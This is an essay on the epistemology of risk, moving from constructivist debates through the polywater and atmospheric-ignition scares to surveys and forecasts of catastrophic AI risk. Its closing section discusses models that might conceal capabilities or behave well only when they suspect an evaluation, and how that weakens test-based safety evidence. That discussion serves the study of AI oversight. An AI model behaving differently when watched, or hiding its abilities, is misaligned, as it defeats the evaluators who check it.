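The psychologist Paul Slovic takes a similar position without starting from insurance. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) argues that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed". The US National Science Foundation illustrated the idea in a 1996 article with a scene at the gates of a nuclear power plant. Protesters chant that they want to keep their children safe, and the manager shouts back that they are in more danger driving there than from an accident at the plant. Slovic thinks both sides have assessed the risk and both are somewhat right.

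Slovic reports in *The Psychology of risk* that experts' judgments of risk closely follow technical estimates of how many people a hazard kills each year. Lay people's estimates of those deaths are somewhat like the experts'. But when asked how risky a hazard is, lay people give more weight to other things, such as whether it could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations. The protesters could therefore accept the manager's figures and still think the plant riskier than the drive. It would then be misleading to say that they had got the facts wrong.

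Knowledge doesn't seem to explain all such differences. When Slovic and his colleagues surveyed British toxicologists, the women rated risks to society as moderate or high much more often than the men did. We would need to know what each toxicologist meant by "high" before deciding whether they disagreed about any chemical. But the finding makes it hard to believe that experts judge the size of a risk from the evidence alone.

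In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky ask why people worry about some dangers and not others. They wanted to explain the sudden concern about pollution in the West, particularly in the United States. They begin by observing that nobody can attend to every danger. We can't know the risks we face, they say, but we must act as if we do. In their view, which dangers people choose to worry about depends on how their society is organised and whom they are ready to blame.

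One of their examples is the Lele, a people in what was then Zaire. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the Lele suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, but singled out only lightning, infertility and bronchitis as dangers to worry about. They tended to blame these on the wrongdoing of powerful people. *Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review of later research, similarly describes how some issues turn into political disputes over blame while people tolerate others.

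This is good evidence that a society's list of worries is not just a list of its greatest dangers. But leprosy harmed the Lele whether or not they worried about it, and it makes sense to say they overlooked it only because it was a danger to them. There can also be good reasons to leave a risk out. The Swedish railway planners left out risks they couldn't influence, and people without a cure for leprosy may have had a similar reason to worry about something else. We also can't learn how many people pollution makes ill from an explanation of why Americans came to fear it. Similarly, when critics explain fears of AI as an ideology, they don't show how dangerous AI is.

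Slovic defends his slogan by saying that risk assessment is inherently subjective and blends science with psychological, social and political factors. Möller replies that wishful thinking and political interests may also bias estimates of the world's oil reserves, but it doesn't follow that oil is unreal, or that one driver can't have less of it in her tank than another. He also doubts that Slovic can accept that danger is real while denying that risk is, since what counts as a danger seems to depend just as much on human concerns.

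The comparison shows that biased estimates of risk don't imply that the risk is unreal. It doesn't show that every risk estimate refers to something real, since people could also give biased estimates of something that doesn't exist, such as the number of ghosts in a castle. Our evidence for oil comes from drilling, and our evidence for the town's fire rate comes from houses that have burned down. A type of reactor that has never had an accident has no comparable record, so the engineer's figure needs some other support.

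### Choosing what to count

Constructivists can make a better argument, which doesn't depend on bias. To state how great a risk is, someone has to choose a unit, a period and a kind of loss. The town's fire risk is 0.2% per house over one year but about 6% over a 30-year mortgage (1 − 0.998³⁰ ≈ 0.058). Both figures will be higher if we also count kitchen fires that leave the house standing. These choices aren't discoveries about the town, so it may seem that no figure exists until someone has made them.

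The choice of period matters least. Anyone who knows the yearly rate, and that it stays the same, can calculate the rate for 30 years, so the two figures describe the same fact, as miles and kilometres can describe the same distance. American coal mining became safer per ton but slightly more dangerous per worker, and converting one of these figures into the other also requires knowing how much coal each miner produced. But both figures were true before anyone decided which to publish, so it is misleading to say that no figure exists before the choice.

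Slovic's most difficult examples concern the loss. Suppose one hazard kills ten people who would each have lived another eight years, and a second kills four children who would each have lived another 70. The first causes more deaths, but the second causes more lost years of life (4 × 70 = 280, against 10 × 8 = 80). Slovic points out that measuring lost years gives more weight to the deaths of the young, while counting deaths treats all ages as equal, and that each is a value judgment. So even when all the facts are known, they don't determine which hazard is the greater risk. If "how great is the risk?" is a request for a single ranking, constructivists are right that it has no answer until somebody assigns the weights.

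Their argument leaves it possible to be wrong about a hazard. A report that the first hazard killed four people would be false whatever weights we used. And once a regulator has decided to count years of life, her preference can't make the first hazard the worse of the two.

Hermansson defends the ideal of objectivity against a common argument that objective analysis must be value-free, dispassionate and impartial, and that there are no objective risks because risk analysis fails to meet this standard. She draws on feminist epistemology, which interprets objectivity in a way that is more sensitive to context. The philosopher Helen Longino, for instance, has argued that a scientific community is more objective the better it responds to criticism from people with different assumptions. On this approach, a mining study that gives only deaths per ton becomes more objective if a union leader can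 object and get deaths per worker included, even if her motive is not impartial.

MacGillivray (2019) defends the older ideal for weighing evidence, choosing models and estimating quantities. He thinks analysts should aim at correspondence with reality in these tasks, and that values should come in openly, in a separate analysis of what to do. He is responding to a well-known argument that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because how much evidence they should require before calling a chemical safe depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. He replies that an analyst can report how uncertain she is, without calling the chemical safe or unsafe, and leave the decision to people who state what they value.

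The two proposals are more compatible than they might seem. MacGillivray gives good advice to someone estimating the town's fire rate, who shouldn't lower her figure out of sympathy for owners of thatched houses. But someone must first decide whether to count burned houses, injuries or deaths, and Longino's kind of criticism can reveal what that choice leaves out. Both proposals also assume that there is something to describe well or badly.

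Aven does too, although he regards the results of risk assessments as social constructions. In the University of Stavanger podcast, he rejects the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's claim that risks and perceptions of risk are the same. He says this makes no sense, because people's perceptions can include how much they like or dislike something, which a professional assessment should leave out. He agrees with much of what the science scholar Sheila Jasanoff says about risk being culturally embedded, but takes her to be describing risk assessments. He says scientific procedures can reduce the influence of social factors on these assessments but can't remove it entirely.

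He also thinks lay people sometimes judge risks better than experts do, because experts may look only at probabilities and past data and ignore how much they don't know. Lay people couldn't do better if the official assessment defined the risk, or if each person's perception were the risk, because then no one could be mistaken.

Asbestos shows how expensive such mistakes can be. For decades insurers sold American companies liability policies at prices that didn't allow for the diseases asbestos would cause in the companies' workers. When the claims arrived, they contributed heavily to losses of about £8 billion at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, between 1988 and 1992. In Ewald's terms, these illnesses were not yet a risk, because nobody had grouped and priced them, but workers were still falling ill at a certain rate.

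With asbestos, we can say what the insurers got wrong, because we can count the people who fell ill. Aven's distinction is harder to apply to an event that has never happened. He recommends stating both how likely the event seems and how strong the evidence is, for example that a scenario has a probability below 1% but that this judgment rests on questionable assumptions. This is more honest than a bare number. But if the event has no underlying rate, unlike the fires and the asbestos illnesses, the probability can be correct only as a statement of what the evidence supports or of some objective chance.

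## Polywater and atmospheric ignition: feared catastrophes that could not happen

In October 1969, Nature published a letter by Frank Donahoe, a physicist at Wilkes College in Pennsylvania, about polywater, a supposed new form of water. "I regard the polymer as the most dangerous material on earth," he wrote. He thought that if any of it escaped from a laboratory, it might turn all ordinary water into polywater. There was no record of how often this happens because it had never happened, and it never could have, because polywater did not exist.

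During the Second World War, some physicists working on the atomic bomb worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. Unlike polywater, air and atomic bombs exist, but physics rules out such a fire. In both cases the objective chance of a catastrophe was zero, although for a time the evidence did not clearly show this.

### A thimbleful of strange water

In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist in the Soviet city of Kostroma, condensed water vapour in sealed, hair-thin glass tubes. According to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020), he found a few weeks later that the liquid had separated into two parts, the lower one denser than water. Boris Deryagin, who directed a leading institute in Moscow, took up the research. His team reported that the dense liquid froze at about −40°C and boiled at around 200°C.

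Deryagin came to believe that polywater was the most stable form of water, which is why it seemed dangerous. Contact with a more stable form of a substance can convert a less stable form into it. For example, very pure water can stay liquid below 0°C, but it freezes on contact with an ice crystal. In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* (1963), a form of ice that is solid at room temperature falls into the sea and freezes all the oceans.

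In June 1969 the American chemist Ellis Lippincott and his colleagues reported that the liquid's spectrum, the pattern of light used to identify a substance, matched that of no known substance. They suggested that its water molecules were linked in a honeycomb, and named it polywater. Donahoe wrote his letter four months later, in response to published evidence from a respected laboratory. Time magazine reported that Lippincott considered the danger slight but thought scientists should handle polywater with care until they knew more.

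Other scientists doubted that polywater existed. In September 1969 a chemical physicist told Physics Today that he was not convinced the samples were pure water, and suspected that they had absorbed silicates during preparation. Nature printed three replies to Donahoe. One was by a group that included J. D. Bernal, a celebrated British scientist who had told Deryagin that polywater was the most important physical-chemical discovery of the century. Another was by Douglas Everett and two colleagues, who reported the next year that their own samples behaved like a silica gel. The third was by a writer named Anderson. *Polywater*, a review by Manning, Adams and colleagues (1972) for the Canadian government, lists the three replies and dismisses Donahoe's letter as science fiction.

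Polywater formed in tubes of glass or quartz, which consist largely of silica, as does most sand. In 1970 the chemist Joel Hildebrand objected that if silica helps polywater to form, it is hard to understand why any ordinary water is left, since water and sand have been in contact for millions of years. We can't tell from this objection whether polywater is imaginary or merely unable to spread, but the oceans would be safe either way.

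Chemical analysis settled the matter. At a conference in April 1970, Lippincott said that he had found impurities and was struggling to repeat his results. Denis Rousseau of Bell Labs had aimed a laser at a sample, which burned and turned brown, something pure water would not do. He later wrung sweat from his T-shirt after a handball game and found that the sweat's spectrum matched polywater's. When Manning and colleagues made the liquid themselves, it seemed to be mainly a solution of silicic acid, which comes from glass. They also had an explanation for its apparent growth. Deryagin's columns of liquid lengthened when water vapour condensed on them, as would a column of any solution that attracts moisture.

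Chemists took years to find this out because the samples were so small. Time reported that all the polywater in the world would fill little more than a thimble, and many samples weighed less than a millionth of a gram. Martin Chaplin of London South Bank University adds that chemists at the time didn't expect quartz to dissolve noticeably in water, and he rejects the idea that the original experiments were careless. In 1973 Deryagin agreed with his critics. According to Physics Today's *Anomalous water an end to the anomaly*, his group had found silicon or other impurities in even its cleanest samples.

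### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The physicist Edward Teller raised the fear about the atmosphere at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley with colleagues who were planning the atomic bomb. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that he was thinking of nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. Two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse, but they repel each other electrically, so they must collide very fast to fuse. An atomic bomb might heat the surrounding air enough for some nuclei to do so. If this heated the next layer of air enough for its nitrogen to fuse as well, the reaction would spread around the world.

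J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory that built the bomb, took the worry seriously enough to travel to Michigan that summer to discuss it with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project. Hans Bethe, who became head of the laboratory's theory division, estimated that a chain reaction was very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Wiescher and Langanke write that ignition therefore "could not be deemed impossible" before the first test, in July 1945. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, watched that test. The flash lasted so much longer than he expected that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

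Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case for safety in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the test. The reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them. The three physicists therefore calculated

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production.

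If the safety factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. Since there were no measurements, the calculation used assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as that two nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide hard enough to touch. The safety factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air got hotter. Its lowest value was only about 1.6, according to the abstract quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*.

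The figure applies to air at more than 100 billion degrees, so it does not indicate a narrow escape. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around a bomb at about a million degrees. For water, he calculated that even at 20 million degrees the most likely reactions would replace at most one part in 10²⁶ of the lost heat. He also pointed out that stars contain the same elements as air and water, which would burn up quickly there if they reacted easily at such temperatures.

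Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less certain. In their 1946 report, they concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, so more work was highly desirable. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why this mattered. Fusion turned out to be less likely than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed.

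### The story of three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the account, in which Compton said he would have stopped the project if calculations had put the chance of vaporising the Earth above about three in one million. Buck wrote that the figure came out slightly lower and the project went on.

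Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated this figure in his 1975 article "The Ultimate Catastrophe". Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe felt that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Many of the words she attributes to Compton appear almost verbatim in his 1956 memoir, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place.

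Another reason for doubt is that the physicists' calculation doesn't produce a probability. It compares two rates of energy and gives a ratio, such as 1.6. If Compton did have a figure of three in a million, it must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from someone's estimate of how likely the calculation was to be wrong. Such an estimate would be reasonable, but there is no good evidence that anyone made one.

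Bethe had been less categorical before he answered Dudley. Soon after the war, Time reported, he told a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the atmosphere or the sea. The properties of nitrogen did not change between the two statements. They are compatible if the earlier one was about what the evidence supported and the later one was about what could happen.

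### Two ways for a risk not to be real

In both cases, it is natural to say that the risk was never real. The polywater tubes contained only dirty water, which can't convert an ocean into polywater. On a relational account of risk, the ocean was an object at risk, but nothing threatened it. In the atmospheric case, the bomb and the air both existed, and nitrogen nuclei can fuse, but the reaction couldn't sustain itself.

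Atmospheric ignition also differs from an impact by asteroid 2024 YR4, which was going to miss Earth. The asteroid would have hit if its orbit had been slightly different, whereas no small change to the bomb would have ignited the air. In 1979 the physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in the water and a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded. So when we say that physics ruled out the catastrophe, we are also holding fixed what the planet is made of and roughly how large bombs can be. This is reasonable, as it is for the anatomy of Hansson's grass snake. On the same basis, there was no risk that polywater would convert the oceans, however frightened Donahoe was.

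Still, someone who said in November 1969 that polywater posed a small risk could have been right in another sense, relative to the evidence available then. The published spectrum was some evidence that the substance existed, and Deryagin's belief that it was more stable than water was a reason to think it might spread. Hildebrand's objection and the suspicion of impurities were evidence on the other side. Overall, the probability of a catastrophe was low but not zero. It would have been a mistake to call it 50% or to be certain that the oceans were safe.

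It is harder to say how long the atmosphere posed a risk in this sense. Wiescher and Langanke emphasise that the measurements came only after the war. But Bethe argued in 1946 that existing theory was enough, because even with the strongest possible resonance (an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily), the result was far below what a chain reaction needs. He said much later that he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute". If his argument was as good as it seems, the evidence was close to decisive well before Oak Ridge, although he conceded that some scientists might see a remote chance that their theories were false at some point.

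### How far to trust a proof of safety

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for that kind of doubt. Suppose a report concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. This is really the probability on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

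In their example, the argument looks very solid, and we put the probability of a serious flaw at one in a thousand. We also think that a catastrophe would be very unlikely even if there were a flaw, and put that probability at one in a thousand too. The result is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report had instead declared the catastrophe impossible, the first term would be zero, but the second would still give one in a million.

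The one-in-a-million probability describes how strongly a reader's evidence supports ignition when she can't rule out a mistake in Bethe's proof. It can't be an objective chance, because if nitrogen can't sustain a chain reaction, the chance of ignition is zero even if the proof contains a mistake. The reader and Bethe can therefore both be right, even though she gives ignition that probability and he calls it impossible.

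Her figure depends on two numbers that are hard to estimate. To estimate the probability of a flaw, Ord and colleagues start with retractions of biomedical papers. Journals retract only about six papers in 100,000, but one analysis estimated that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. This raises the reference class problem, because biomedical papers may be a poor guide to a calculation by the country's best nuclear physicists. A closer and less reassuring comparison is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that scientists at Los Alamos predicted in 1954 would explode with a force of 4–8 megatons. They had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the actual force was 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

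The probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The 1946 report overestimated how readily nitrogen fuses, but correcting this made ignition seem less likely. An error would have mattered only if it understated the danger by enough to erase the whole safety margin. An enormous margin is therefore a good reason to set this probability low, unless the theory behind the margin is wrong.

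Ord and colleagues argue that when the report's figure is one in a billion, nearly any allowance for error in the argument will raise it, because there is hardly any room below it. This is their reply to the objection that, if we are uncertain about the argument, the true probability could just as well be lower. They accept that doubt would lower a very high estimate in the same way.

Some doubt about an argument will always remain, but a second argument can reduce it. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand probability of a serious flaw, the probability that both are flawed is one in a million. The case against atmospheric ignition grew stronger in this way, as Bethe's theory, the evidence from stars and the Oak Ridge measurements all supported the same conclusion. They were not fully independent because, as Bethe noted, our idea of the temperatures inside stars also rests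 on theory.

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety study for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, put the probability of a disaster at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about thirty steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, far higher than the risk it was meant to bound. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a figure may follow from his assumptions, but nobody can be that confident that the assumptions are correct.

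The Brookhaven argument had a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth, the Moon or the stars we can see. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even if most planets don't. They repaired the argument with evidence about when planets form, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Unlike Rousseau's sweat test, Hildebrand's objection to polywater has the same gap, because if the oceans had turned into polywater long ago, nobody would be here to notice.

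### What settled the two questions

Dudley and Bethe both opposed nuclear war. Dudley's opposition may have made him too ready to believe in the ultimate catastrophe, but Bethe wrote that there were many good reasons to oppose nuclear war and no need to add a false one. Those who reassured the public also had motives, since many of them worked for the laboratories that built the bombs.

None of these motives affects how nitrogen behaves. In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, Batzel (1975), the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, set aside Dudley's "pejorative comments" about nuclear energy and weapons research and reported that his staff had simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air, assuming that nitrogen fuses far more readily than it does. The reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. The polywater question likewise depended on the sodium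 and silicon in the samples, not on whether Donahoe wanted attention or Deryagin wanted a Nobel Prize. Dismissing a warning because of the motives behind it, as some critics do with AI, would have given the right answer in both cases, but only by luck.

### Which remote possibilities to ignore

Hansson uses polywater to show that it can be wise to disregard a remote danger. He argues that if chemists had heeded the warning, they would not have tried to repeat the experiments, and we might still not know that polywater doesn't exist. This is a good argument against a ban on research. But Donahoe's letter also gave the more moderate advice to treat polywater like the most deadly virus "until its safety is established". Scientists study deadly viruses in sealed laboratories. Similar precautions would have made the research on polywater slower and more expensive, but chemists could still have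 found the sweat and silica in the samples.

Hansson argues that we can't take every remote possibility into account, because almost any decision might lead to disaster in some unforeseen way, but that we can't ignore them all either. If someone proposed to release a chemical into the stratosphere to counteract global warming, he thinks it would be reasonable to object solely because it might have unforeseen effects, even after its supporters had answered every specific worry. So we should take some remote possibilities seriously, but there is no agreed test for deciding which. Hansson notes that researchers have done very little work on this problem.

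Ord and colleagues consider whether their formula would forbid us to drop a pencil, and their answer suggests part of a test for which dangers we can ignore. We can't completely rule out that dropping the pencil would destroy the world, but we know of no way it could, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two possibilities cancel out. This lets us ignore dangers for which nobody can suggest a mechanism, but Donahoe and Teller both had one. We could instead ignore any danger whose probability is below some threshold. However, we would need to know that probability, and for a very unlikely catastrophe, most of the probability may come from our doubts about the calculation.

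Scientists could settle both fears because they could safely test a small part of each process. Fusing a few nitrogen nuclei in an accelerator can't ignite the air, and a speck of polywater in a spectrometer was unlikely to reach the sea. The chemical in the stratosphere is harder to test this way because nobody knows which unforeseen effects to look for.

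## Catastrophic AI risk: what could make an estimate right or wrong

Thousands of people have estimated the probability of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks it is effectively zero. Neither can count past catastrophes of this kind or predict one from the laws of motion, so it isn't obvious what would make one estimate better than the other.

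### What people have estimated

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) explains that participants got one of three questions about extinction. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked about the same outcome, but only if it happened because people couldn't control advanced AI. The third repeated the first but set a limit of 100 years.

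A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had held a tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. For four months they made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives the median estimates for AI and reports that the two groups hardly moved closer together.

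*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at an event at Harvard. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reports on a survey of American officials, nearly half of whom had served in the Defense Department.

| Who answered | Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
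| Another group in the same survey | The same, because people can't control advanced AI | Median 10% |
| Experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | The same | Median 0.38% |
| Audience at Harvard, before the event | As in 2023, with an added remark about "unimpeded" AI | Median in the 40–60% range, mean 50.5% |
| Current and former US officials, 2026 | Humans lose control of AI | Dozens gave at least 10% |

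We can't read these rows as a trend, because the questions differ and people who attend an event about AI and extinction are probably more worried than most. In 2023, the median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was higher than the one for extinction from AI in general. It can't be more probable, since losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Nobody answered both questions, so no individual was inconsistent. But the two groups came from the same population and should have had similar opinions, so the wording probably affected their estimates.

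Experts may also disagree because some know less about the arguments for AI risk. In the 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to protect themselves and acquire resources. The least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas. This may mean that the arguments are persuasive, or only that people who are already worried read more about them.

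### Are the figures too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on such estimates. An insurer can count similar cases, but no past events resemble extinction by AI closely enough, so the reference class problem is much worse here than for a patient with heart disease. Nobody can calculate the risk the way astronomers make their predictions either, because there is no well-tested theory of how AI and society will develop. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call turning such judgments into probabilities "pseudo-quantification".

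They also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions shows skill at estimating the probability of very rare events. A common score for a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If humanity survives until 2100, the median expert will score 0.03² = 0.0009 and the median superforecaster 0.0038² ≈ 0.00001. Someone who gives 61% instead of 60% to an everyday event that then happens improves her score by about nine times the difference between those two scores. Nobody could score the forecasts after extinction, and we will learn almost nothing from survival about which group was right.

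The tournament also included questions with earlier deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that could be checked by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI systems scored much higher than expected on three standard tests. The experts did better on these AI questions, having given the results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, while the superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

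If the three results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI by a factor of

(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) ≈ 17.

But they are not independent, since anyone who underestimates the pace of AI progress will probably be wrong about all three. So the real factor is much smaller. It also concerns how capable AI would become, not whether it would kill people. Still, if a low estimate of extinction risk rests partly on the belief that powerful AI is far away, these results are a reason to raise it. The same pattern has continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had.

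Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that probabilities can supplement scenarios and verbal predictions, and that they make people accountable because we can track whose predictions about AI come true. Accountability is a good reason to ask for numbers about next year's AI, but a weaker reason to ask for numbers about extinction, since we can't score those in the same way.

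Another reply is that a government can't avoid judgments of probability by refusing to write them down. The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that people should revise with new evidence. If a government leaves AI unregulated because it thinks a catastrophe is too unlikely to worry about, it is also relying on an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. But they also suggest that restricting AI would probably make a catastrophe more likely, which is itself a judgment of probability with no past cases to base it on.

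Rough figures can also be good enough for some decisions. If a safety measure is worth taking whenever the probability of extinction is above 0.1%, the median expert and the median superforecaster both have reason to support it. If it is worth taking only above 1%, they should disagree, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the existing figures can't settle whether to take it.

A figure can be unreliable because it misstates a real quantity or because there is no quantity for it to measure. A broken thermometer is unreliable in the first way, since the room does have a temperature. A rating of the room's friendliness as 7.3 out of 10 may be unreliable in the second way. To decide which example an estimate of AI catastrophe more closely resembles, we need to know what such an estimate could be about.

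### A chance that depends on future decisions

There may be an objective chance of catastrophe now, as there is an objective chance that an atom will decay within the hour. Bates seems to reason this way in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, but his main conclusion is that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. He thinks averages are misleading when we are this uncertain about the quantities in the calculation.

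Suppose, with simpler numbers, that there is a 90% probability that we live in a world with a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 10% probability that we live in one with a 50% chance. The average is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059,

or about 6%, although the chance in our world is probably only 1%. If there are such chances, the average is still the right degree of confidence, just as 0.28 was for the woman who didn't know which of two half-lives her atom had. And if there are no such chances, it is hard to say what "the risk in our world" means.

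There are good reasons to doubt that objective chances of an AI catastrophe exist. If the world is deterministic, any chance between 0 and 1 would have to rest on a stable pattern, like the one among coin flips, and very powerful AI may arrive only once.

The outcome also depends on decisions that people haven't yet made. In *When AI builds itself*, the AI company Anthropic describes how AI might come to design its own successors without human help, but adds that this is "not inevitable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is much more pessimistic, but notes that AI companies could choose to stop, or others could stop them.

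Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% if governments and companies slow AI development and 20% if they don't. If s is the chance that they slow it, the overall chance is

s × 0.02 + (1 − s) × 0.20.

The overall chance is 11% if s is 0.5. But if nothing about the present gives s a value, the overall chance has no value either. The chance of catastrophe if nobody slows development might still have one.

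People's choices don't by themselves show that s is undefined. Drivers choose how fast to drive, yet insurers find stable accident rates because they observe millions of drivers. A decision by a few governments and company directors about a new technology has no comparable record. The decision may even depend on the risk estimates. If a respected group announced a 20% risk and governments responded by slowing development, the announcement might make a catastrophe less likely. If no catastrophe then happened, that wouldn't be evidence that the group had been wrong.

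*AI Survival Stories*, by Herman Cappelen and colleagues, describes four ways humanity could survive: scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, people ban the research that would make it so, powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or people can reliably detect and disable systems whose goals would. These differ in how much they depend on decisions. Whether scientific obstacles exist doesn't depend on anyone's decision, although we may not know the answer yet. A ban is a future choice. The goals of AI systems and people's ability to control them depend partly on choices, but for systems that already exist they also depend on facts about the present.

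### What existing systems would do

An AI system has dispositions to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, whether or not those circumstances arise, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A language model produces text in small pieces. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers can therefore start the same model a thousand times from the same point, which a doctor can't do with a patient, and count how often it does something harmful. If the model would take a harmful action in one run out of a thousand, that is a fact about the model in those circumstances, whatever its developers believe.

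Companies make claims about such facts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting their behaviour across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. (A model is misaligned if its goals or tendencies conflict with what its developers intend.) Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, the models might be better at concealing their abilities than it believes, or their tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. In such cases Anthropic would be mistaken about the models, however confident it was.

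Tests reveal such dispositions imperfectly. If a model takes a harmful action in one run out of a thousand, it has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of taking none in 1,000 test runs. If people then use it for a million similar tasks, they can expect about 1,000 harmful actions. When testers see none in n independent runs, they can usually rule out only rates above about 3/n, since a model with that rate would pass all n runs about 5% of the time. For 1,000 runs, this limit is 0.3%.

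The calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, makes this doubtful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that in 96% of cases a model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

Suppose, as a worst case, that a model always behaves well when it suspects it is being tested. Then only the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test, about 40 of 1,000, could reveal harmful behaviour. If all 40 go well, the testers can rule out only rates of harmful behaviour above about 7% in situations where the model doesn't suspect a test.

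AISI's finding doesn't show that this worst case is real. A model can mention that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. It might also suspect a test just as often in ordinary use, in which case its good behaviour in tests would be a better guide. We still need to know whether the suspicion changes what the model does, and whether it arises less often in real work. Even so, the 96% figure shows that good test results alone are weak evidence of safety.

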